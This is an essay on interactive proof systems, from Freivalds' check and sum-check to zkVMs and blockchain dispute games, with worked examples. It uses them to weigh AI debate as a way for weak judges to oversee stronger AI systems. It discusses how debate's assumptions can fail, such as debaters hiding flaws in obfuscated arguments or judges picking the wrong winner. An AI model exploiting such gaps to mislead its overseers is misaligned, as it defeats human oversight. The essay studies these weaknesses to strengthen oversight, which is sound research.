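# What Deployed Interactive Proof Systems Suggest About AI Debate

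## Background: how a weak verifier can check a strong prover

An interactive proof is a procedure that lets a party with little computing power, called the verifier, check the claims of a much more powerful, untrusted party, called the prover. The prover makes a claim, for instance that a certain program outputs the number 17 when run on certain data. The verifier asks questions about the claim, some of them at random, and then accepts or rejects it by a fixed rule. The idea dates from 1985 and remained purely theoretical for some 25 years. Since about 2010, engineers have turned it into working software, much of it on blockchains, where a verifier's acceptance can release large sums of money. In 2018, three AI researchers borrowed the idea to address how a person could judge the work of an AI system more capable than that person.

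The original problem is how a company that rents computers in someone else's data centre can trust the answers it gets back. Walfish and Blumberg, in *Verifying computations without reexecuting them*, review the usual remedies. The company can run the job on several machines and compare the results, but that helps only if the machines do not all fail in the same way, and rented machines often share the same hardware and software. It can recheck a small sample of answers, but that catches errors only if they are fairly common. It can use special trusted hardware, but then it has to trust that hardware. If each answer comes with a proof that is quick to check, the company needs very few such assumptions. It only has to see whether the proof passes, and need not guess in advance what might go wrong.

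### Completeness and soundness

A traditional mathematical proof is a text that a reader can check line by line. In *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems*, Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1985) proposed a looser notion of proof, which they explained by contrasting proofs one can write in a book with proofs one can explain in class. Someone writing a book has to answer every possible question in advance, whereas a lecturer can wait for the questions. In return, the listener accepts a very small chance of being convinced of something false.

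László Babai independently devised a similar proof system in the same year. He called the verifier King Arthur and the prover Merlin, and in *E-mail and the unexpected power of interaction* he describes Merlin as "infinitely intelligent but never trusted". Merlin sees Arthur's coin tosses as they happen, while the verifier in Goldwasser and colleagues' system may keep its tosses secret. Shafi Goldwasser and Michael Sipser later showed that a verifier can check the same claims either way.

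Such a procedure is useful if it has two properties, completeness and soundness. *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge* (Thaler, 2023) defines them for a prover that begins by claiming that f(x) = y, where f is the function to compute and x is the input. Completeness means that if the claim is true and the prover follows the protocol, the verifier accepts with probability at least 1 − δ_c. Soundness means that if the claim is false, the verifier accepts with probability at most δ_s, called the soundness error, whatever strategy the prover uses. By convention, δ_c and δ_s may be as large as 1/3, because repeating the protocol shrinks them.

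The probability in the soundness bound comes only from the verifier's own random choices, so it doesn't depend on how often provers lie, how clever they are or what they want. Goldwasser and colleagues remark that the verifier doesn't need to know what machine it is talking to, as long as it can trust its own coin tosses. The verifier must still carry out every step of the protocol as written.

### A worked example: checking a matrix product

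Rūsiņš Freivalds published the standard first example in 1977, eight years before anyone defined interactive proofs. A matrix is a table of numbers, here with n rows and n columns. The schoolbook method for multiplying two matrices, A and B, uses n multiplications for each of the n² entries of the product, or n³ in all. Faster methods exist, but the fastest that Thaler cites still takes roughly n^2.37 steps and is useless in practice.

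Suppose a prover hands over an n-by-n table C and claims that C = AB. To check this without multiplying A by B, the verifier tosses a coin n times and records the results as a list r of zeros and ones. It multiplies B by r, then multiplies A by the resulting list. Separately, it multiplies C by r. It accepts if the two final lists agree. Multiplying a table by a list takes n² multiplications, so the whole check takes about 3n². For n = 1,000, that is three million multiplications, compared with a billion for computing AB by the schoolbook method.

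If C is correct, the lists agree for every r, so the verifier accepts. If C is wrong, the table of differences D = AB − C has a nonzero entry d, in some row i and column j. The final lists agree in place i only if row i of D, multiplied by r, adds up to zero. That sum is d times the j-th coin, plus a remainder that depends only on the other coins. Suppose the verifier tosses the other coins first, which fixes the remainder. Since d is not zero, at most one of the two outcomes of the j-th coin can then make the sum zero. A false product therefore passes one trial with probability at most 1/2.

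For example, let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (2, 0) and (1, 2). Their product has rows (4, 4) and (10, 8), but the prover claims it is C, with rows (4, 4) and (10, 9). With r = (0, 1), the verifier gets (4, 8) from A and B but (4, 9) from C, so it rejects. It also rejects with r = (1, 1), because the second entries are 18 and 19. The other two possible lists, (1, 0) and (0, 0), miss the error, so a random list exposes it half the time.

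A single trial may catch a false product only half the time, so the verifier repeats it with fresh coins and rejects at the first disagreement. Each trial at least halves the chance that a false product passes, so after 20 trials that chance is at most 1/2²⁰, or one in 1,048,576. For n = 1,000, 20 trials take about 60 million multiplications, still far fewer than a billion. In protocols where an honest prover can also fail through bad luck, the verifier instead takes a majority vote over the repetitions.

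Drawing the questions from a larger pool also lowers the chance of error. In the version that Thaler teaches, all arithmetic is modulo a prime p larger than n², and the verifier picks a single random number r below p and uses the list 1, r, r², …, rⁿ⁻¹. One trial then errs with probability at most (n − 1)/p. Cryptographers typically want an error probability below about 2⁻¹²⁸, since a single accepted lie can be catastrophic.

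Repetition works here because every trial uses new coin flips and the coin flips are the only source of error. If the verifier's multiplication routine had a bug that hid the same mistake every time, 20 trials would be no better than one. The prover also has to commit to C before it learns r. In the small example above, a prover who knew r would be (1, 0) could fill the second column of C with any numbers and pass.

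### What questions add

Freivalds' prover only has to hand over a table, but Goldwasser and colleagues gave an example where the prover has to answer questions. The claim is that a number y is not a square modulo m, meaning that no whole number's square leaves the same remainder as y when divided by m. For a large m with unknown prime factors, nobody had an efficient way to decide this. The verifier picks n random numbers, squares each one modulo m and secretly tosses a coin for each. On heads it sends the square as it is, and on tails it first multiplies the square by y. The prover must report the result of every toss.

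If y is not a square, then y times a square is not a square either, and a prover with enough computing power can tell the two kinds of number apart. If y is a square, every number the verifier sends is a random square, whatever the coin flips were. The prover can then only guess, and it guesses all n coins correctly with probability 1/2ⁿ. Getting them all right therefore convinces the verifier that y is not a square, which it could not have worked out alone.

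This protocol works because the prover cannot see how the coins fell. Thaler explains that asking questions does not help a verifier unless it tosses coins, because without them the prover could predict every question and write out the whole conversation beforehand. The exchange would then be no more than an ordinary written proof. Most complexity theorists believe that tossing coins without asking questions does not expand the range of claims a verifier can efficiently check, though it can make the checking faster, as in Freivalds' case.

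### The theorems of 1985 to 1992

For some years, experts guessed that interactive proofs could establish little more than written proofs could. Lance Fortnow and Sipser had constructed an artificial setting in which interactive proofs could not establish even that certain puzzles have no solution. By Babai's account, it took considerable courage after that to attempt anything harder. On November 27, 1989, Noam Nisan announced by e-mail a protocol with several provers for a notoriously hard counting problem. On December 13, Carsten Lund, Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Nisan announced one that needed only a single prover. Their method, which led to the sum-check protocol, makes each answer restrict the next until a lying prover has no consistent answer left. Walfish and Blumberg compare protocols of this kind to a lawyer's questioning of a witness.

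By the end of the year, Adi Shamir had extended the method as far as it can go. In *IP = PSPACE*, Shamir (1992) proved that the claims a verifier can check in polynomial time, by flipping coins and questioning a prover, are exactly those that a computer can settle with a polynomial amount of memory. "Polynomial" means that the resource grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input. The computer may need exponentially more time than memory, so this class, PSPACE, contains problems that seem infeasible to solve directly. One is determining who wins a two-player game of limited length when both sides play perfectly. Merlin can convince Arthur that the first player has a forced win without showing him every line of play.

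Two provers can prove more to a verifier than one can, provided they cannot talk to each other. In *Non-Deterministic Exponential Time Has Two-Prover Interactive Protocols*, Babai, Fortnow and Lund proved that a verifier with two separated provers can check any claim that has a written proof of up to exponential length (MIP = NEXP). The verifier can compare the provers' answers for inconsistencies, as detectives do with suspects questioned in separate rooms. An equivalent arrangement replaces the provers with a single enormous text, which the verifier can consult at any point it chooses. The text is fixed before the first question, so its contents cannot be adapted to earlier questions the way a lone prover's answers can.

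The PCP theorem of 1992 shows that anyone who has a traditional proof can rewrite it as a probabilistically checkable proof, or PCP, with only polynomial growth in length. A PCP is written so that reading a few random places reveals an error with good probability. Walfish and Blumberg note that, with later refinements, one test needs to read only three randomly chosen bits, and repeating the test lowers the chance of missing an error. A 1991 paper that led toward this result said that "a single reliable PC can monitor the operation of a herd of supercomputers". Nobody could build such a system in practice. Thaler estimates that the prover in a naive implementation would take trillions of years, even for very short computations.

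### Arguments and SNARKs

Soundness in these theorems holds against provers with unlimited computing power. In 1986 Gilles Brassard, David Chaum and Claude Crépeau relaxed this requirement with argument systems, which are sound only against provers with limited computing power. Convincing "proofs" of false claims may exist, but finding one should take more computation than any cheater has, usually because the cheater would first have to break a cryptosystem. The soundness of an argument therefore depends on a conjecture about what nobody can feasibly compute, as well as on what its designers have proved.

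A PCP is quick to check but long to send, and sending all of it would cancel the saving. If the conjecture holds, the prover can instead send a short cryptographic fingerprint of the PCP, which prevents it from changing the text later, and then reveal only the places the verifier asks about. Designers can also replace the verifier's random questions with the output of a hash function, a public scrambling function, so that no live verifier has to take part. The result is a SNARK ("succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge"), a short, single-message argument that the prover did a computation correctly. "Of knowledge" means that the prover must possess the data that make the claim true, such as a password; it is not enough that such data exist. Many SNARKs are also zero-knowledge, meaning they reveal nothing beyond the truth of the claim.

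In many SNARKs, anyone can also check the prover's single message, whereas the transcript of a live exchange convinces only the verifier who took part, since that verifier could have made it up afterwards. This suits a blockchain, where thousands of strangers have to agree on what happened. In all general-purpose systems of this kind, someone first has to translate the program into a list of equations, called a constraint system or circuit, and the proof is then about those equations.

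### Human judgment as an oracle

In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) consider a language model that learns to draft long legal contracts. Nobody has equations for whether a contract protects the buyer, so a person has to judge whether each passage is right. Having someone read an entire contract carefully just to grade one draft would be far too expensive.

Theorists model such cases with an oracle, a source of answers whose inner workings the protocol cannot inspect. In the contract case, a program could ask the oracle about every clause in the draft and combine the answers into a verdict. The prover claims to know that verdict. The verifier can consult the same oracle only a few times, because each consultation represents an hour of a person's attention.

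A theorem relativizes if it still holds when every party has access to the same arbitrary oracle. IP = PSPACE does not relativize. The 1989 protocols turn the computation into polynomials, and the verifier asks the prover about values that never occur in the computation itself. This requires a formula, which a black-box oracle does not provide. The artificial setting of Fortnow and Sipser was an oracle, and their result misled people because it ruled out only methods that work for every oracle. This obstacle returns for AI. The alignment team of the UK AI Security Institute, quoted by Chen and colleagues, holds that a result on interactive proofs must relativize to be relevant to AI safety.

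The oracle is an idealized model of a person. It always gives the same answer to the same question, regardless of who asks or when, and its answers count as correct by definition. A sound protocol in this model stops a prover from misreporting what the human would say, but it offers no protection when the human would say something false.

### Debate, and the question of the judge

In AI debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question and attack each other's case, and a weaker judge, either a human or a model, decides who won. The judge does not have to find the flaw in a long argument alone, because the opponent is as capable as the speaker and has a strong incentive to point it out. An idealised form of debate can decide any problem in PSPACE, and unlike Shamir's theorem, this result relativizes. Chen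 and colleagues list three assumptions behind debate: the debaters have the right incentives, they are equally able, and one of them tells the truth. The last assumption depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, and Irving, Christiano and Amodei noted that this may or may not be true in a given case.

Every theorem in this section needs a verifier that follows its rules exactly. It must add correctly, and it must reject when two values that should be equal come out as 18 and 19, however persuasive the prover is. Software comes much closer to this than people do, so deployed proof systems have mostly tested other assumptions: that certain computations are infeasible, that the prover cannot predict the questions, that the equations express the claim people care about and, in systems built on disputes, that somebody will contest a false claim. There are public records of what happened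 to those assumptions once money depended on them. Debate needs assumptions similar to several of these, and it also relies on a judge who may pick the wrong winner and make the same mistake when asked again. We therefore need to find out how the other assumptions fared in deployment, and what follows for debate when the verifier is a person.

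## The first working systems and the cost of a proof

The early interactive protocols were impractical because the prover needed exponential time. Walfish and Blumberg estimate that a proof written the way the PCP theorem prescribes would have needed more bits than there are atoms in the universe.

In 2007, Yuval Ishai, Eyal Kushilevitz and Rafail Ostrovsky showed how a prover can commit to a huge PCP without writing it out. In 2008, Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum designed GKR, an interactive proof in which an honest prover needs only polynomial time. Within five years, research groups had built working systems from both ideas.

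### From a program to equations

Both approaches begin by compiling the program into a circuit, a network of simple gates joined by wires. The prover runs the circuit on the input and records the value on every wire in a transcript. If the claimed output is wrong, no valid transcript exists, because at least one gate's output must disagree with its inputs.

Each gate then becomes an equation that holds only if the gate worked correctly. When the wires carry bits, "z₃ is z₁ AND z₂" becomes z₃ − z₁z₂ = 0. An OR gate becomes z₃ − z₁ − z₂ + z₁z₂ = 0, and a NOT gate that turns z₁ into z₂ becomes 1 − z₁ − z₂ = 0. In the posted version of their survey, Walfish and Blumberg print the NOT equation with a plus sign before z₂. With that sign, a gate that correctly turns 0 into 1 gives 2 instead of 0, so an honest prover fails and ordinary testing would catch the error. A missing equation is harder to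 spot, because honest proofs still pass without it.

A program that outputs y = 1 if two bits, x₁ and x₂, differ needs five gates: a = NOT x₂, b = NOT x₁, c = x₁ AND a, d = x₂ AND b, and y = c OR d. Suppose both inputs are 0 and the prover claims that y = 1. If it fills in the other wires honestly, then a and b are 1, c and d are 0, and y − (c OR d) is 1 instead of 0. It can fix that equation by setting c = 1, but then c = x₁ AND a fails, and any other choice of values also breaks at least one equation.

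The verifier can test all five equations at once by combining their left-hand sides, e₁ to e₅, into the polynomial Q(t) = e₁t + e₂t² + e₃t³ + e₄t⁴ + e₅t⁵. If every gate is right, Q is zero for every t, but if any gate is wrong, Q is zero for at most five values of t, since a nonzero polynomial of degree at most five has at most five roots. With arithmetic modulo a large prime p, a random t therefore fails to detect an error with probability at most 5/p. For a million gates the bound is a million divided by p, which is still negligible if p has 128 bits.

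Q is hard for the verifier to compute at the chosen t because it depends on every wire value, and reading them all would take as long as running the program. The verifier cannot ask the prover for Q(t) either, because the prover would always answer zero. The early systems differ mainly in how they solve this problem.

### Sum-check: one random question per variable

GKR relies on interaction between prover and verifier, using the sum-check protocol that grew out of the e-mailed discoveries of 1989. Sum-check tests a claim that a polynomial's values, summed over every combination of zeros and ones for its variables, equal a stated total. With 30 variables the sum has more than a billion terms, but the verifier asks only 30 questions. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) point out in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that each entry of a matrix product is a sum that the protocol can test.

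A small example uses the polynomial g(x, y, z) = 2xy + 3yz + 5xz. Four of the eight combinations of zeros and ones give nonzero values, which are 2, 3, 5 and 10, so the true total is 20. All arithmetic is modulo the prime 1,009, although the numbers here never get that large.

In the first round the prover leaves x open and adds up g over the four combinations of y and z. This gives the line 14x + 3, which the prover sends to the verifier. The verifier checks that the line's values at x = 0 and x = 1, which are 3 and 17, add up to 20. It then picks a random value for x, say 6, where the line's value is 87. The prover now has to show that g(6, y, z), summed over y and z, is 87, a claim with one fewer variable and half as many terms.

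The second round works the same way for y. The prover sends 27y + 30, and the verifier checks that 30 + 57 = 87, then picks y = 2 at random, which gives 84. In the third round, the prover sends 36z + 24, and the verifier checks that 24 + 60 = 84, then picks z = 4, which gives 168. No variables remain, so the verifier computes g(6, 2, 4) itself. It gets 24 + 24 + 120 = 168 and accepts.

Now suppose the prover claims that the total is 21. The honest line would fail the first check, so the prover has to send a different one, such as 15x + 3. Two different lines meet in at most one point, so at a random x the prover's line almost certainly gives another false total. The table shows how the honest and dishonest provers answer the same questions.

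| Round | Honest line | Lying line | Question | Honest value | Lying value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14x + 3 | 15x + 3 | x = 6 | 87 | 93 |
| 2 | 27y + 30 | 27y + 33 | y = 2 | 84 | 87 |
| 3 | 36z + 24 | 39z + 24 | z = 4 | 168 | 180 |

The lying prover passes every check before the last because it chooses each line to fit its previous answer. It fails at the end, when the verifier computes 168 but the prover has committed to 180. The lie would have gone undetected only if the verifier had picked the point where a false line crosses the true one. The chance of that is at most 1/1,009 per round, or 3/1,009 in all. Real systems use far larger primes. If a variable appears to a higher power d, the prover sends a curve instead of a line, and the chance per round rises to at most d/p.

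The verifier's questions, 6, 2 and 4, are values that no bit can take, so sum-check needs a formula for g and does not relativize. The verifier must also be able to compute g at one point without the prover's help. The prover does most of the computation. It goes through all the terms in the first round, half as many in the second, and so on, for a total of about twice the number of terms.

### GKR: checking a circuit layer by layer

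GKR applies sum-check to a layered circuit in which each gate adds or multiplies two values from the layer below. The prover first claims an output, which can be written as a large sum over pairs of gates in the layer below. A "wiring" polynomial in the sum picks out the pair that feeds the output gate. Sum-check reduces the claim about this sum to claims about the lower layer's values at two random points, and the verifier combines these into a single claim by asking one more random question. The two parties repeat this for each layer until they reach the input, which the verifier knows, so it can check the last claim directly.

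The verifier never sees the values in the middle of the circuit, but it must compute the wiring polynomial at a random point in every layer, which it can do quickly only if the wiring follows a regular pattern. In 2012 Graham Cormode, Michael Mitzenmacher and Justin Thaler published an implementation, CMT, which exploited such patterns to cut the prover's work by orders of magnitude. Walfish and Blumberg attribute CMT's speed partly to its using no cryptography. But it could handle only circuits made of similar parallel blocks, and it could not handle comparisons such as "less than". In 2013 Thaler refined it, reducing the prover's work for certain classes of problem to between 10 and 100 times that of simply running the computation. GKR's guarantee assumes a live verifier, and researchers have since found attacks on versions that replace the verifier's questions with a hash function.

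### Commitments and hidden questions

The line of work that began with Ishai, Kushilevitz and Ostrovsky handles less regular programs. It is based on two tables. The first lists the weighted sum of all the values in the transcript for every possible set of weights, and the second does the same for the products of pairs of values. To find Q(t), the verifier works out the weights for its t, reads one entry in each table and adds the results. Both tables are exponentially longer than the transcript, so no prover could write them down, but any single entry is easy to compute on demand. Ishai, Kushilevitz and Ostrovsky found a way for the prover to commit to the rule that generates the entries. The verifier then asks for a few entries, including some that only test whether the answers follow such a rule.

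Srinath Setty, Walfish, Blumberg and others turned this into a system called Pepper in 2012. They replaced circuits of AND and OR gates with equations between large numbers, which describe most programs far more compactly. A person still had to write Pepper's equations by hand. Its successor, Ginger, had a compiler to write them. Ginger also let the prover supply extra values to express conditions that plain arithmetic handles badly. For instance, a and b differ exactly when some number w satisfies (a − b)w = 1, so the prover can show that they differ by supplying w. In 2013, Zaatar extended the approach to all programs without side effects.

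Pinocchio, also from 2013, encrypts the verifier's questions in advance. The prover can compute answers to the encrypted questions without learning which entries they ask for, so the verifier can reuse the questions for every later run of the same program. Zaatar's verifier needs new ones for each batch. Anyone can check a Pinocchio proof, but they have to trust whoever generated the questions.

### What the early systems cost

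Walfish's research group, which had built several of these systems, re-implemented the main ones and ran them on identical machines. One test was to multiply two 128-by-128 matrices of 64-bit numbers. Computing the exact product on the verifier's own computer took 103 milliseconds (ms). The next table gives the verifier's time per product after setup, and the number of products it must outsource before it saves time overall. The group extrapolated these break-even numbers and all the results for the TinyRAM system, which could not yet run a computation this large.

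| System | Verifier's time per product | Products needed to break even | Suitable programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMT | 36 ms | 1 | regular, parallel circuits without comparisons |
| Thaler's refinement | 12 ms | 1 | certain highly regular computations |
| Ginger | 14 ms | 980,000 | programs with repeated structure and few branches |
| Zaatar | 26 ms | thousands | programs without side effects |
| Pinocchio | 10 ms | thousands | programs without side effects |
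| TinyRAM | 10 ms | 265 million | almost any C program, but only short runs |

The large numbers come from setup work. Ginger's verifier uses about a day of processor time to prepare its questions and then saves 89 ms per product, so it saves time overall only after nearly a million products. For TinyRAM, the preparation would take about nine months.

Even these results make the systems look better than they were. With ordinary floating-point arithmetic, the verifier's computer could do the multiplication in 3.5 ms, faster than any of the systems could check it. Walfish and Blumberg acknowledge that papers reporting less work for the verifier at this size had chosen very slow baselines. Checking compares better with larger matrices, because the verifier's work grows with the number of entries while the work of multiplication grows faster. Outside Thaler's special cases, the prover's overhead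 was several orders of magnitude. Walfish and Blumberg called the systems "basically toys", though ones that had improved on naive versions of the theory by factors of up to a trillion.

Many ordinary programs translated inefficiently. A circuit has no loops, so the compiler has to copy a loop's body once for every possible repetition, and it must know the maximum number of repetitions in advance. A processor can test whether one 64-bit number is at most as large as another in a single instruction, but in equations the prover typically supplies the difference as 64 separate bits, each with its own equation to show that it is a bit. Memory access was even less efficient. In Pantry, a 2013 system that let programs use stored data, each access took tens of thousands of times as much work as a basic arithmetic operation, because the constraints had to include a cryptographic hash.

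TinyRAM avoided most of these limits by translating a simple processor into a circuit instead of translating the program. The circuit contained one copy of the processor for each step, and the processor read the program as data. This made the circuits orders of magnitude larger than Pinocchio's for the same task. Buffet, from 2015, combined TinyRAM's treatment of memory with Pantry's direct translation. It could handle nearly all of the C language and required far less computation.

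### From STARKs to zkVMs

In 2018 Eli Ben-Sasson and three colleagues described STARKs, proof systems that rely on hash functions and need no secret setup. The prover encodes its transcript with an error-correcting code, which spreads any error widely, and commits to the result with a tree of hashes. Xia and colleagues explain that systems in this family can work with numbers of 31 to 64 bits, while those based on elliptic curves need about 256 bits. Processors compute with the smaller numbers much more efficiently.

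TinyRAM's idea became practical once proofs took less computation. A zkVM has a single constraint system for a simple processor, and developers compile ordinary code to run on that processor. The prover can split a long run into pieces, prove them at the same time on separate graphics processors (GPUs), and then produce one short proof that all the others pass verification. Engineers call this last step recursion.

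### Proving Ethereum blocks

The most public test of zkVMs is Ethereum, a blockchain that adds a block of transactions every 12 seconds. Validators, the computers that vote on each block, check it by rerunning every transaction. The Ethereum Foundation, which funds work on the network, wants to let them check a proof instead. In July 2025, *Shipping an L1 zkEVM #1* (Gold, 2025) set the Foundation's target, which is that a prover should prove 99% of blocks within 10 seconds, on equipment that costs at most $100,000 and draws at most 10 kilowatts, about what an ordinary house can supply.

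That December, *Shipping an L1 zkEVM #2* (Kadianakis, 2025) reported for the Foundation that zkVMs had met the speed target. The time per proof had fallen from 16 minutes to 16 seconds and the cost by a factor of 45, and 99% of blocks took less than 10 seconds to prove on the target hardware. The post does not state which machines were used for the 16-minute and 16-second times. It then discusses whether the proofs are sound enough, for which the Foundation has set separate targets.

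Individual developers have reported more detailed results. In May 2025 the company Succinct proved Ethereum blocks in 10.3 seconds on average using 200 RTX 4090 cards, a type of gaming GPU, according to The Block's *Succinct introduces zkVM ‘SP1 Hypercube,’ claims real-time Ethereum proving*. In July 2026 Sun (2026) reported in *Proving Ethereum in Real Time on 4 GPUs* that a preview version of the zkVM OpenVM needed only four of the newer RTX 5090 cards. It averaged 5.0 seconds per block over 7,200 blocks, a full day's worth, and proved 99% of them within 9.7 seconds each. In October 2026 the company ZKsync reported that it had proved 99% of another 7,200 blocks within 10 seconds each on a single professional card, according to EconoTimes' *Celestia Posts 3.07 Tb/s Fibre Result as ZKsync Tests Ethereum Proving* (2026).

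A proof now costs a fraction of a cent. Ethproofs (2025), a public project that compares provers, calculates the cost by multiplying the number of GPUs by the proving time and the median rent of an RTX 5090, typically $0.37 to $0.47 an hour. For Sun's four cards and five seconds, that gives between 0.2 and 0.3 cents. The formula leaves out idle time, so an operator who rents the four cards all day to prove every block pays more, about 0.5 to 0.6 cents per block.

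Whether this is fast enough depends on how long Ethereum allows for a proof, which *L1-zkEVM Roadmap 2026* puts at one to two seconds, rising to six to nine after a planned change in how the network builds blocks. The four-card prover would miss even the longer window for some blocks. With 16 cards, Sun's system finished 99% of blocks within 3.7 seconds. In October 2026 an Ethereum Foundation engineer was running proofs on a test network in six to seven seconds, with eight cards for each of two versions of Ethereum's software. According to EconoTimes' *Ethereum Sepolia Trial Produces Block Proofs in 6 to 7 Seconds* (2026), the engineer advised validators to keep running transactions themselves and not to vote based on the proofs yet.

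All these results are for blocks that users happened to produce, but an attacker can design a block to be slow to prove. Ethereum charges for computation in units called gas and limits the gas in each block. Ethereum Foundation's *Repricings for block proving part 1* warns that gas prices do not yet reflect the work of proving, so some operations use little gas but take a lot of work to prove. Its sequel, *Repricings for block proving part 2*, calculates that a prover must sustain 7.5 million gas per second on every kind of block to prove 60 million gas in eight seconds. Hashing is one of the operations that are slow to prove, and blocks need a lot of it to prove what is in Ethereum's stored data. The kinds of programs that suited proof systems badly in 2013 still do, and they now determine the safe gas limit for the whole network.

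### Proving what a language model computed

Proofs about AI systems take far more computing time, though the time needed is falling. Xia and colleagues cite a system that takes nearly 15 minutes to prove one pass of 2,048 tokens (word fragments) through a model with 13 billion parameters. FlashProve, which Anthropic released in November 2026, handles a model with 400 billion parameters, of which about 17 billion are active for any one token. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports that it proves about 110 tokens per second on a single data-centre GPU. Proving takes roughly 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as producing the reply, and checking the proof takes 17 seconds on an ordinary processor.

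Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) explains that such a proof lets users confirm that a reply came from the model they were promised and not from a cheaper substitute. The proof gives no evidence that the reply is true or its advice is good, which is the kind of question debate is meant to settle.

### What made proofs cheaper, and who still pays

Better protocols and software produced the largest savings. The trillion-fold improvements of the early years came from better theory and engineering, while computers improved far less. For recent systems, the clearest evidence is Sun's comparison of two OpenVM versions on the same 16 GPUs, where the average time fell from 3.9 to 2.4 seconds. Sun credits most of this drop to executing the program faster before proving starts, which is ordinary software engineering.

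Restricting the class of computation speeds up a prover most when the computation has a very regular structure. Thaler's prover reached an overhead of 10 to 100 times in 2013 by giving up generality, when general-purpose provers were orders of magnitude slower. Neural networks also benefit because they consist largely of matrix products, which a prover can handle using sum-check with work proportional to the size of the matrices.

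Sharing setup work across proofs lowers the average setup time per proof without making any single proof faster. FlashProve's operator spends 39 minutes computing a cryptographic fingerprint of the model, then reuses it for about 16 million requests, which averages about 0.15 ms per request. Sharing saves no time for a program that runs only once.

Hardware has mainly shortened the wait for a proof. If 200 GPUs do the work of one in a two-hundredth of the time, the total cost stays the same. Succinct's 2025 run used about 2,060 GPU-seconds per block, and Sun's 2026 run used 20. Faster cards account for part of that hundredfold drop, and the two runs covered different blocks, so the drop does not measure progress in proof systems alone. Xia and colleagues note that speeding up one step of a prover often just makes another step the bottleneck.

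The prover still does most of the computation when the system runs. The verifier's share has become so small that Gold's plan has each validator check about three proofs from different zkVMs, to protect against a flaw in any one of them. Checking the extra proofs takes validators very little work, but producing them roughly triples the proving work. Verifiers also no longer do most of the setup work that made Ginger and TinyRAM uneconomic, since zkVMs reuse one constraint system for every program.

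The work of writing constraints has changed more than it has shrunk. Pepper's users wrote equations for each computation by hand. With a zkVM, application developers write ordinary code, and a small group of specialists writes the constraints for the processor and for computationally heavy operations that are handled separately. Far fewer people now have to get the equations right, but a mistake by one of them can affect every program that runs on the system.

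## Dispute games on blockchains: two parties and a referee

With a SNARK, every claim needs a proof, even the true ones that nobody doubts. A dispute game avoids most of that work. One party posts a claim without a proof, and anyone who thinks it is false has a set time to object. If someone does, the two sides narrow their disagreement to a single step of the computation, and a referee checks that step. Dispute games are the deployed systems closest in form to AI debate, because in both, two capable parties defend opposite answers before a referee who could not work out the answer alone.

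### Refereed delegation

The idea is almost as old as interactive proofs. *Refereed Learning* (2025) traces it to 1988 work by Uriel Feige and colleagues, in which a weak verifier faces two or more provers, one of them honest. The verifier is not told which prover is honest, but it can treat the provers as competitors.

*Rational Proofs with Multiple Provers* (2015) reviews what such a referee can settle. If both provers see every message, the game can settle any claim in PSPACE, as can an idealised debate. Feige and Joe Kilian later proved that a referee who questions two provers separately, over polynomially many rounds, can settle exactly the problems a computer can solve in exponential time.

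Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2011), in *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers*, applied the idea to cloud computing. A client sends the same job to several servers and gets the right answer as long as one of them is honest, even if all the others agree on a wrong answer. The same three researchers built a prototype for Windows programs, called Quin, and reported in *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013) that it ran efficiently on live cloud servers. According to *Refereed Learning*, protocols that assume one honest prover are also simpler and much more efficient than those that trust no prover.

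### Narrowing a dispute to one step

*BoLD* (Alvarez, Arneson and colleagues, 2024) explains the procedure with a defender, Daria, and a challenger, Charlie. Suppose a program starts with 1 and, in each of eight steps, doubles the number and adds 1. The correct results are 3, 7, 15, 31, 63, 127, 255 and 511. Daria got 129 instead of 127 in step 6, so she claims the final result is 519. In each round, she posts her result for the midpoint of the disputed stretch, and Charlie picks the half he disagrees with.

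| Round | Disputed steps | Daria's midpoint | Charlie's value | Half that Charlie disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 8 | 31, after step 4 | 31 | steps 5 to 8 |
| 2 | 5 to 8 | 129, after step 6 | 127 | steps 5 and 6 |
| 3 | 5 and 6 | 63, after step 5 | 63 | step 6 |

Both sides now accept that the number was 63 after step 5. The referee doubles it, adds 1, gets 127 and rules against Daria.

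Daria could not have avoided being caught by posting different midpoints, because the disputed stretch always starts from a number that both sides accept and ends with a false one. If she posts a true midpoint, there is an error in the second half, and if she posts a false one, there is an error in the first half. If Daria had been right and Charlie had been lying, all her midpoints would have been true, and the last step would have passed the referee's check.

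Doubling the length of a computation adds only one round. In a run of 2⁴⁰ steps (about 1.1 trillion), 20 halvings leave about a million steps in dispute, and 40 leave one. The state after each step includes the program's whole memory, so the parties post short cryptographic fingerprints of their states instead of the full states. Arbitrum's first dispute system reduced the number of rounds by cutting each disputed stretch into k parts instead of two, which divides the number of rounds by log₂ k. With k = 32, 40 rounds become eight.

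Sum-check also reduces a large claim to a small one, but unlike halving, it needs random questions and a formula for the computation. In halving, the referee only has to carry out one step correctly, and that step could be an oracle query, so the method relativizes. But the honest side must know the correct state at every midpoint. A computer can find that state by rerunning the program, whereas a debater may be unable to locate the flaw in a long argument, a problem known as obfuscated arguments.

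### Ethereum as the referee

Truebit, which Jason Teutsch and Christian Reitwießner described in 2017, used dispute games to settle the results of computations too large for Ethereum to run. Optimistic rollups apply the same idea to whole blockchains. A rollup runs its users' transactions on its own computers and records the results on Ethereum. An optimistic rollup posts these results without a proof, and a program on Ethereum treats them as correct unless somebody objects in time. The two best-known optimistic rollups are Arbitrum One and Optimism's OP Mainnet.

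On Arbitrum One, a participant called a validator posts a claim about the network's state about once an hour and backs it with a deposit. Anyone moving money from Arbitrum back to Ethereum must wait until the relevant claim survives the challenge period. If a validator posts a rival claim, the two sides narrow their disagreement to one block, then to a range of 2²³ instructions within that block, and finally to a single instruction, as Arbitrum's *Overview of BoLD* explains. Ethereum then executes that instruction itself. A dispute can cover up to 2⁶⁹ steps.

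Each side has a clock, as in chess, that runs during its turn. A side whose clock runs out loses, so a dishonest party cannot win or stall for ever by not moving. But an attacker could make an honest party run out of time by keeping that party's moves off Ethereum. Alvarez and colleagues therefore require a challenge period of at least C_max + D. C_max is the total time an attacker might block honest transactions, about a week on a cautious estimate, and D is the time an honest party needs to make its moves, typically several hours.

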